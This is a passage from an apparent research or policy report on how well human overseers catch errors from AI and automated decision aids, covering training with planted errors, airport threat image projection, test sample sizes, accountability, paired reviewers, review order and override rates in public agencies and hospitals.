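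In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault until the system was in a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised on missed alarms. The groups were tiny, about eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The students with practice also checked the system's readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

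By the next missed alarm, the difference had disappeared. The students who had only been warned now overlooked the fault 22% of the time, apparently because one failure during the test had taught them what the others had learned in training. Learning this way is harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital it harms a patient, and the radiologist may never find out that she missed a bleed.

Practice on missed alarms did not help students recognise a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misidentified the last fault, 74% of students ordered the repair it suggested, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, so telling them to check more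 would not have helped.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen the aid give false diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. People evidently learn to distrust the function that has failed them. A radiologist who has practised on bleeds the CT tool missed should search unmarked scans more carefully, but she may still believe false marks just as readily, so her training has to include both kinds of error.

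### How airports test their screeners

Airport security has used planted errors in daily work for decades. Screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which very few passengers pack. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at one European airport.

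The software there added a fictitious threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictitious. If it was, the threat's image disappears and she examines the bag again. Otherwise, a colleague searches the bag. The system records every hit and miss, and screeners know it is monitoring them. They usually move to another position after about 20 minutes.

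Screeners who scored higher on projected images were also better at finding real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the screeners' projection scores, which came from 1.2 million projected images over four years. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. The odds of finding it were almost half again as high for screeners whose projection score was one standard deviation higher, a difference that would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%.

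There is less evidence that projection makes screeners better. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They also had no comparison group working without projection. The argument for an effect is mainly theoretical: people find more targets when targets are common, and they learn from feedback about misses they would otherwise never discover.

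Regulators make screeners prove their skill repeatedly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), anyone who operates X-ray equipment must pass a standardised image test before certification and must recertify at least every three years. Recertification includes the image test and an evaluation of on-the-job performance. Those who do not complete it within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose their permission to screen. The regulation also defines training by its results, such as the "ability to correctly interpret images produced by security equipment", whereas the AI Act requires only "necessary" training.

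US screeners face a proficiency review every year. Those who fail part of it two or three times can lose their position, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Managers check projection scores monthly and must send anyone who scores below a secret target to remedial training.

GAO also found gaps in data collection and training evaluation that could easily occur in a hospital or bank. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports sent no projection results to the national database, partly because the software did not work with new X-ray machines and staff had switched it off. GAO has since recorded its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, gave its whole workforce eight hours of extra training after government inspectors covertly tested checkpoints in 2015. But it did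 not evaluate any of its courses by their effect on results, for example by comparing operational data from before and after the training.

### Why the scores are too high

Projected threats are easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine 600 images from an airport's own system. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bags had a larger effect. The projection software often put weapons in trays of loose items or nearly empty bags, where they are easy to see. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate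 fell by about ten percentage points.

Hospitals that plant AI errors would face the same problem. If the errors come from a small archive, radiologists will begin to recognise them, and if an administrator invents them, they may be cruder than the tool's own. Past failures of the same tool, confirmed by later scans, would make better tests, but hospitals would need to replace them regularly. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, and screeners' scores still rose so high that good screeners became difficult to tell from very good ones.

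Airport systems of this type also record only hits and misses, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms, because screeners stop many bags for harmless reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Some systems show a complete stored image of a bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a real one, and can mix in stored bags that contain no threat. A test for AI overseers should likewise include outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, or it will reward people for rejecting everything.

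A test can also overstate performance if the people being tested recognise it. When the TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than they had in the local tests, probably because they had recognised the local testers, some of whom were colleagues or local officials. A hospital department that writes and runs its own test of overseers could get inflated results for the same reason.

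The analogy with AI is also limited because the X-ray machines in Buser's study did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners searched without advice. Projection shows that an employer can measure a catch rate during ordinary work without endangering anyone, but it does not show that planted errors protect people from wrong advice. The spacecraft experiment is better evidence for that, although it was small.

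### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors in a radiologist's work over several weeks and she catches 30. Her measured catch rate is 60%. If the 50 are a fair sample of the errors she might meet, an approximate 95% interval for her true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured rate and n the number of planted errors. With p = 0.6 and n = 50 this gives 0.6 ± 0.14, or 46% to 74%. The hospital cannot tell whether she misses a quarter of the errors or more than half.

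The table shows how the interval narrows, assuming that the radiologist checks 1,000 outputs a month and that 2% of them are planted errors, a little below the rate at the airport Buser studied.

| Planted errors | 95% interval if she catches 60% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% | 1 month |
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 2½ months |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 5 months |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 20 months |

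Showing that someone meets a minimum standard is just as demanding. To show with the same confidence that her catch rate is above 80%, the radiologist would have to catch at least 46 of 50 planted errors. A ten-question quiz is too short to show this, even if she answers every question correctly.

Buser and colleagues asked how many images are needed to rank screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Few AI overseers will encounter that many planted errors in six months.

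Measuring a whole department's catch rate is quicker than measuring one radiologist's. Ten radiologists who each see 50 planted errors give 500 results, enough to estimate their average catch rate to within about four percentage points. A hospital would need about 80 results before a training course and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%. For a rise from 60% to 70%, it would need about 360 each time. Most departments could therefore evaluate training for the group as a whole within a few months, but they should be cautious about ranking individual radiologists on a single round of tests.

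To measure the wrongful override rate, the hospital needs outputs that it knows are correct. If the radiologist rejects 8 of 200 such outputs, her rate is 4%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 7%. At 1% she would do little damage, but at 7% she could easily introduce more errors than she removes.

Planting more errors gives an answer sooner, but it also changes the overseer's best threshold for overriding the AI. The overseer in the theoretical example has a sensitivity of 2 and weighs misses and false alarms equally. If 1% of the AI's outputs are wrong, her best threshold lets her catch only 10% of them. If the hospital adds 20 planted errors to every 1,000 outputs, wrong outputs become three times as common, and she should lower her threshold. Her catch rate then rises to about 23%, and her wrongful overrides rise from about 0.5 to 3 per 1,000 outputs.

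This is a benefit if the hospital wants her to be more suspicious, and it is part of the reason airports project fake threats onto baggage scans. But the catch rate stays higher only while the hospital keeps planting errors. If a hospital tests its radiologists intensively for a month and then stops, they will be less alert afterward than they were when it measured them.

### What to teach and what to test

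General AI literacy training has the least evidence of helping people catch more errors. None of these trials compared people with and without it, and the physicians in Pakistan were still easily misled after 20 hours of it. Such a course may still be worth giving to help people use correct output, and the AI Act's literacy duty requires little more than this.

Knowledge of the particular system is more promising if it helps the overseer decide which outputs to doubt. An overall accuracy figure does not do that, since the students who estimated the AI's error rate well still followed it. An overseer of the CT tool would benefit from knowing that it tends to miss thin, low-grade bleeds and to mark harmless calcium deposits. The traffic-light trial also suggests this, because its most informative cue was about the individual case.

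Practice with feedback has the strongest experimental support, although most of that support comes from 23 students working with a simulated spacecraft. A hospital could start with a few dozen archived scans that include the AI's missed bleeds, false marks and correct readings, and show each radiologist the confirmed diagnosis as soon as she answers. It could then mix more archived cases into her normal work at a low, steady rate, identifying each one as a test before she signs a report. US federal agencies must already assess the operators of high-impact AI but can choose how, so they could adopt this kind of test without a rule change.

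## Experiments on responsibility, second reviewers and order of review

Besides requiring training, Article 26(2) of the AI Act makes the deployer assign oversight to particular people, presumably because people check more carefully when they know the job is theirs. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by telling some people that they will have to answer for their work, having people check a machine alone or in pairs, and varying whether people see the machine's answer before or after forming their own.

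Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to somebody. A hospital that names a radiologist as overseer gives her responsibility, but she becomes accountable only if somebody reviews her decisions and asks her about them.

### Answering for accuracy, speed or procedure

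In the best-known experiment on accountability and automation (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students flew a simulator with an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were not accountable. Those who expected to answer only for a narrower part of the task, such as speed, did not show the same reduction in errors.

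A radiologist who answers for accuracy has a reason to search the scans that the CT tool left unmarked, which takes time. If she answers for the number of scans she reads per hour, the easiest way to do well is to check only the tool's marks. If she answers for procedure, for instance because a log records whether she opened every image, she can scroll through them all without seeing the blood. Even accountability for accuracy can push her too far in one direction. Patients with missed bleeds return to the hospital sick, whereas few people complain about a false alarm, so she may simply override the tool more often.

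Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, tests a purely procedural duty. Some students were told that they could verify an automated aid's instructions against their gauges, and others that they must. The aid gave six wrong instructions. The first group followed 3.8 of them on average and the second 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help either. A third group, who were told to verify and also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it, followed 2.6. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not alert them.

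Later experiments on accountability are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent and took longer to decide. The extra time suggests they thought more, but the task required cooperation rather than catching errors.

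Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their simulator study, but it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Accountability may work only when a person feels it. Or careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might achieve little. Airline pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so the researchers' instructions may have added nothing.

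An experiment on hiring comes closer to what an employer might do under the AI Act. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), participants used an AI-based dashboard to choose between job applicants. Some read general information, some read about the system's errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but those told they were responsible neither checked more nor chose better. Those told about the errors checked somewhat more and were more satisfied with their decisions, but they did not choose better either.

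This result may differ from Skitka's because people had different expectations about whether anyone would look at their work. Reading that she is responsible doesn't tell a person whether anyone will. Wilkins points out that in the earlier accountability experiments the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, which puts pressure on participants that few workplaces can sustain. Most of the experiments were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

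The effect of accountability also depends on whom the overseer answers to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but can decide worse when they try to anticipate what somebody else would prefer. A radiologist whose manager is proud of the new CT tool may find it safer to agree with the tool. Some overseers do report being afraid to override. To hold the radiologist accountable for accuracy, the hospital would have to ask about the outputs she accepted as well as those she rejected, and know which were wrong.

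### Two people checking the same output

Organisations that don't trust one checker often add another. Suppose two people each catch 60% of an AI's errors and their misses are independent. Both miss an error with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people tend to miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other. If half the errors are easy and each person catches 90% of them, and the other half are hard and each catches 30%, each person catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 60%.

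The benefit also depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. In the table, Overseer A from the first example, who catches 60% of errors and rejects 4% of correct outputs, has an equally able and fully independent colleague.

| Arrangement | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overseer A alone | 30 | 38 | 58 |
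| Two checkers, either can override | 42 | 74 | 82 |
| Two checkers, both must agree to override | 18 | 2 | 34 |

If either reviewer can override the AI alone, the pair catches the most AI errors but also leaves the most errors in the final decisions, because both reviewers' wrongful overrides take effect. If both must agree to override, the pair catches fewer AI errors but leaves fewer errors overall. Under this rule, two reviewers who each added more errors than they fixed when working alone fix more than they add. An organisation should let either reviewer override when a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, and require agreement when the two are about equally bad.

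In experiments, pairs have done worse than this arithmetic predicts. The NASA report compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "pilot" flew the simulator and a "co-pilot" helped to monitor it while doing multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events, and participants overlooked an average of 1.85 of them (31%). If one person working alone misses 31%, two independent people should miss about 10%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected that difference, but the report found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, either in overlooked events or in wrong instructions followed.

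These results may not apply to trained crews, because the participants were students, one of whom was busy with sums. NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots in two-person crews, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. According to *Automation*, automation bias persisted there too, so trained crews can still make these errors. The simulation had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so it doesn't show how many errors the second pilot prevented.

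Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016) studied why a second person adds so little. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, did three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to monitor an automated process, and they could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two readings. Some were solely responsible for this task, while others learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same process and that only the pair's joint result would count.

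People with sole responsibility fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Those working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Psychologists call this tendency to put in less effort on a shared task social loafing. Pairs checked 125 diagnoses if we count any that either partner had verified, which was not significantly more than one person alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

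The loss came from reduced effort, not from partners neglecting the same diagnoses. Two people who each check 85 of 144 diagnoses at random should cover about 120 between them, and these pairs covered slightly more. If each partner had worked as hard as the people working alone, the pair would have covered about 137.

A later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), found a remedy in individual feedback. In its two experiments, people who worked with a partner and expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and again the pair did no better than one person. People who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked and caught about as much as people working alone, and the pair then outperformed the individual. Both groups had a partner and the same task, but people expecting individual feedback knew that somebody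 would see what they had missed. This is some of the best evidence in the field that answerability improves detection.

These results bear directly on the AI Act's two-person check of biometric matches. In the earlier example, two officers who each stop 80% of false matches together stop 96% if their errors are independent. But if sharing the job lowers each officer's catch rate by a quarter, to 60%, the pair stops 84%, only slightly more than the 80% one officer stops alone. Having the officers verify separately does not prevent this. Cymek and colleagues' participants still loafed when they had partitions between their workstations and were told not to talk.

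Separating the officers also does not make their errors independent, because both are looking at the same pair of faces. A face recognition system is likely to produce false matches between people who look alike, and both officers are most likely to be wrong about those faces. A police force that wants the full benefit of two checks should record each officer's verdict before she sees the other's, plant some known false matches, and tell each officer how many she caught.

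### Supervising an AI instead of a colleague

An overseer may also judge work differently because she believes a machine produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI had. The exercise deserved 8 in some versions and 2 in others, so the grade was too harsh or too lenient. Teachers could detect the error from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

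Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they believed an AI had given it. Leaving the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would put a teacher three points from the fair grade. On average, teachers' final grades were 1.4 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points when they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. The raw averages differ by less, at 14%.

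For grades that were too generous, the label made no clear difference, though the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that a combined analysis did find a significant difference between the two cases. Teachers also corrected generous errors less than harsh ones overall, leaving average gaps of 1.8 to 1.9 points, perhaps because they dislike lowering a student's grade.

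Goulas and colleagues' explanation for the harsh grades is less convincing. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both cases. The teachers answered these questions after grading, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The label had a clear effect on teachers who rated their own technological skills highly, and little effect on those who didn't. This should worry anyone who relies on AI literacy alone, although the ranges for some of these subgroups overlap, and confidence with technology is not the same as training in its faults. The result still gives employers a reason not to pick an overseer merely because she is confident with technology.

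In these experiments, people were free to disagree with the machine. *Don't blame me* varied how much freedom they had. The 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone in ten emergencies. Each time, an alarm sounded and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

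Participants with six, four or two options did not clearly differ in how responsible they felt, but those with one option felt much less responsible. Accuracy was higher only among those with one option, because the AI had already made the choice for them. People therefore performed best when they felt least responsible, which counts against the idea that feeling responsible is enough. The experiment cannot show whether feeling responsible helps people notice errors, because the alarm alerted participants to them.

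The participants with a single option still had a veto, and they used it in 22 of about 700 decisions. But rejecting the action could not save the drone, so the veto was of little use. A bank clerk who may refuse an AI's loan decision but cannot make a different one is in much the same position. Overseers with the authority to intervene should also have a workable alternative to the AI's decision.

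### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

A hospital can change the order in which a doctor and an AI give their opinions without appointing anyone or changing the tool. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its diagnoses and next steps either before or after the clinician did. It then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

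Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who saw it after answering on their own scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer, but some of their improvement may have come from taking another look at the case. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

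This favours letting the AI go first, but only for getting the benefit of a good system. The AI alone averaged 87%, as high as either group of clinicians, so any order that brought clinicians closer to its answers was likely to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their result is weak evidence about the catch rate. However, they found that consulting the AI second lowered the clinician's score on these decisions in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

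An experiment on diagnosing skin conditions points the other way. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, made diagnoses with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But when the AI's answer came first, physicians too were more inclined to defer to it, particularly if it came with an explanation. Deferring helps when the AI is right, so this is evidence that the AI influenced physicians more, not necessarily that they made more mistakes.

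The two studies are broadly consistent. Seeing the AI's answer first shifts people's judgments towards it, which improves accuracy on average if the AI is better than they are but reduces it in the cases where the AI is wrong. Judging first preserves an independent opinion only if the clinician sticks to it, and many physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not.

The AI's opinion can lose its independence as well. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the clinician went first and the system received her answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, but her answers apparently influenced it. A second opinion that repeats the first catches few additional errors. Software could keep both opinions independent by having the AI answer before it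 receives the clinician's diagnosis, and hiding the result until she has recorded hers.

Whether a person or an AI leads the work may matter, as well as the order in which they review it. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams assessing whether social science research can be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams that worked without it.

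### How close these experiments come to testing the legal duty

None of these experiments took staff who were already checking an AI at work and randomly gave some of them a formal post as overseer or protected authority to overrule it. The closest evidence on the post comes from Cymek and colleagues, who found that sole responsibility led people to check a third more diagnoses than shared responsibility did. This supports naming one person instead of leaving the job to a team, but it doesn't show what a hospital gains by naming a radiologist who already signs every report. The hiring experiment suggests that announcing someone's responsibility may achieve nothing by itself.

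The drone experiment, which varied the choices on a screen, comes closest to testing the effect of authority. It could not reproduce what an employee risks by contradicting a system her employer has bought.

A group of hospitals could test both duties at once. It would name a random half of its radiologists as overseers of the CT tool. In a separate random draw, it would give half of all the radiologists a written guarantee that they need not justify an override. Each radiologist would review 50 planted errors along with outputs known to be correct. If radiologists' catch rates typically differ by about ten percentage points, a trial with roughly 45 radiologists would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 70% due to either measure.

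## Override rates in hospitals, public agencies and AI agents

Override rates vary widely between workplaces. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed about one recommendation in 170, while doctors in some American hospitals have dismissed most of the drug warnings on their screens. These rates don't measure how often the counsellors or doctors were right, so they don't establish that the counsellors trusted their software too much or the doctors too little.

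### Job centres, police and prisons

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get almost no help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that a counsellor interviewed each person and ticked standard answers, and the software calculated a profile from these and existing records. Counsellors could change the result. Ministry figures from 2015 show that they did so in 0.58% of cases, and that 49.3% had done so at least once.

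Changing a profile took time because the counsellor had to type a justification. The system also logged the change for the ministry to see, and a message on the screen reminded her of this. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

Counsellors rarely overrode the program, although in an official evaluation 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their daily work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Counsellors could also influence the profile by choosing which answers to tick, which an override log would not record. For example, the form had no box for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address.

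In Spain, a police officer who takes a report of partner violence fills in a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén rates the risk of another attack. Officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). They can raise the rating but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which an officer thought the rating was too high. Raising it makes more work for the police, who must reassess a medium-risk case every 30 days and a low-risk case every 60. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating the decision to the system.

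Some evidence suggests that the final ratings were poor at identifying the women in most danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports on a leaked document about 15 women who were killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker. Fourteen of them (93%) had one of the two lowest ratings. In 2015, the earliest year in Eticas' figures, 94% of all active cases had those ratings, so the women who were killed had been rated much like everyone else. But 15 deaths is a small sample, and the system was then designed to predict any new assault, not killings, which follow about one report in 10,000.

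The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain added a separate homicide scale in 2019 and announced a major overhaul in January 2025. The 95% figure predates both changes. As of August 2024, the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

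Catalan prisons have used a similar tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. It rates an inmate's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and staff consider the rating when they decide on leave and parole. About 100 of them act as validators, who can disagree with the rating. A Catalan official said that they agree with it "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This estimate is not supported by a count or tied to a specific period.

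A validator's override may also be disregarded. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, and prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose the inmate's release. A validator who expects this has less reason to override a score.

### Doctors who dismiss most warnings

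Hospital ordering software warns doctors when a prescription may interact with another drug, duplicate it or trigger an allergy. Many of these systems follow fixed rules and are not AI in the modern sense, but the doctor, like an overseer of AI, must decide which outputs to reject. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found override rates from 49% to 96% in earlier studies.

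Some later studies also had experts judge whether the overrides were appropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, counted 157,483 alerts on about two million prescriptions. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and reviewers considered 53% of the overrides appropriate. In the same group's 2018 study, which covered three years at a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of alert, about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

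The averages hide large differences between types of alert. In the 2018 study, reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2.2% for alerts advising a change of drug because of poor kidney function. Telling these prescribers to override less would have been good advice for the kidney alerts but not for the duplicate-drug alerts. The hospital could do more by removing useless duplicate-drug alerts and finding out why prescribers reject the kidney advice.

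Wrong overrides can also harm patients. Adrian Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care (*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, 2018). Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This difference supports the reviewers' judgements, although the sickest patients may have been more likely both to receive a risky prescription and to suffer an injury.

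Overriding a drug alert often takes a click or a choice from a list of reasons, far less than the Polish counsellors had to do. Making overrides harder changes the rate. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same interaction warnings. One hospital showed every warning the same way, and its doctors accepted 34% of the most severe ones. The other blocked any order that triggered a most severe warning, so acceptance of those warnings was 100% whatever the doctors' judgement.

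| System | Override rate | What the figure covers | What an override costs the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | 0.58% | All profiles, ministry figures from 2015 | Typed justification, logged for the ministry |
| VioGén, Spanish police | About 5%, upward only | A study from 2014 | More frequent reassessment of the case |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | 5% or less | An official's estimate | Justification, which prosecutors may disregard |
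| Outpatient drug alerts (Nanji, 2014) | 52.6% | 157,483 alerts | Usually a click or a reason from a list |
| Inpatient drug alerts (Nanji, 2018) | 73.3% | Three types of alert over three years | Usually a click or a reason from a list |

### What can be inferred from an override rate

Overseers A and B had equal override rates, though only B reduced errors. An override rate does set limits, however, if someone knows roughly how many outputs were wrong. Every override is either a caught error or a wrongful override, so

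override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × wrongful override rate).

The share of errors that overseers catch cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58% of them caught at most 12% of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught every one. Nobody has established which error rate is closer to the truth, and it is unclear what would count as a wrong profile in a system that allocates help by "employment potential".

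According to the official audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the full version of RisCanvi failed to give a high rating to 81% of the former inmates who reoffended, and gave one to 6% of those who did not. Singh and Castillo found that 39% of people released between 2010 and 2019 went back to prison for a new offence within five years. At these rates, the tool would misclassify about 356 of every 1,000 people released. If staff change at most 50 of those 1,000 ratings, they can correct at most 14% of the errors.

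This calculation is rough because it combines different groups of inmates and counts a medium rating as a failure to warn. Counting medium ratings as warnings, as a 2014 official report did, would make little difference to the total. With that report's accuracy figures, the tool would miss fewer reoffenders but raise many more false alarms, and the total would be about 352. A low ceiling does show that agreement in 95% of cases is no reassurance about a tool that is wrong this often. It does not prove carelessness, since nobody can foresee every new crime.

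If the override rate is higher than the share of alerts that are unnecessary, doctors must be rejecting some useful alerts. For example, if they override 73% of alerts and only 30% are unnecessary, they must be rejecting at least 61% of the useful ones. If 80% are unnecessary, they may not be rejecting any useful ones.

Even the studies with expert reviewers don't show what share of bad alerts were caught or what share of good ones were rejected, because the reviewers judged only overridden alerts. In the outpatient study, prescribers rightly overrode about 28% of all alerts, wrongly overrode 25% and accepted 47%. If every accepted alert was sound, the prescribers caught all the bad alerts and rejected 34% of the good ones. If half the accepted alerts were unnecessary, they caught only 54% of the bad ones and rejected 51% of the good ones. To measure both rates, a hospital also has to review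 a sample of accepted outputs.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong values for some inputs, and staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The fault made it possible to tell which scores were wrong.

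Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it.

This is some of the best field evidence that people can resist a machine's errors. The errors arose by accident in ordinary work, so staff had no reason to expect them, and no researcher had chosen errors that were easy to spot. Staff could have resisted them without noticing that the tool was faulty. If a worker forms her own view of a family and gives the score only some weight, she will depart from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, because the wrong ones are further from her view.

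An overseer needs information of her own to catch an AI's errors. The hotline workers spoke to the caller and could look up the family's records. But a Polish counsellor had about five minutes with each person, and a validator who sees only the form and the score has little to check the score against. Separate information also seems to have helped the clinicians who outperformed the knee-scan AI, but overseers need time to use it.

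The study is less informative about other kinds of error. Even its "correct" score was a prediction and could be wrong about a particular child. When a model misjudges a case despite having the right inputs, the worker may make the same mistake from the same records. Lower adherence to wrong scores also doesn't show what share of them the staff corrected.

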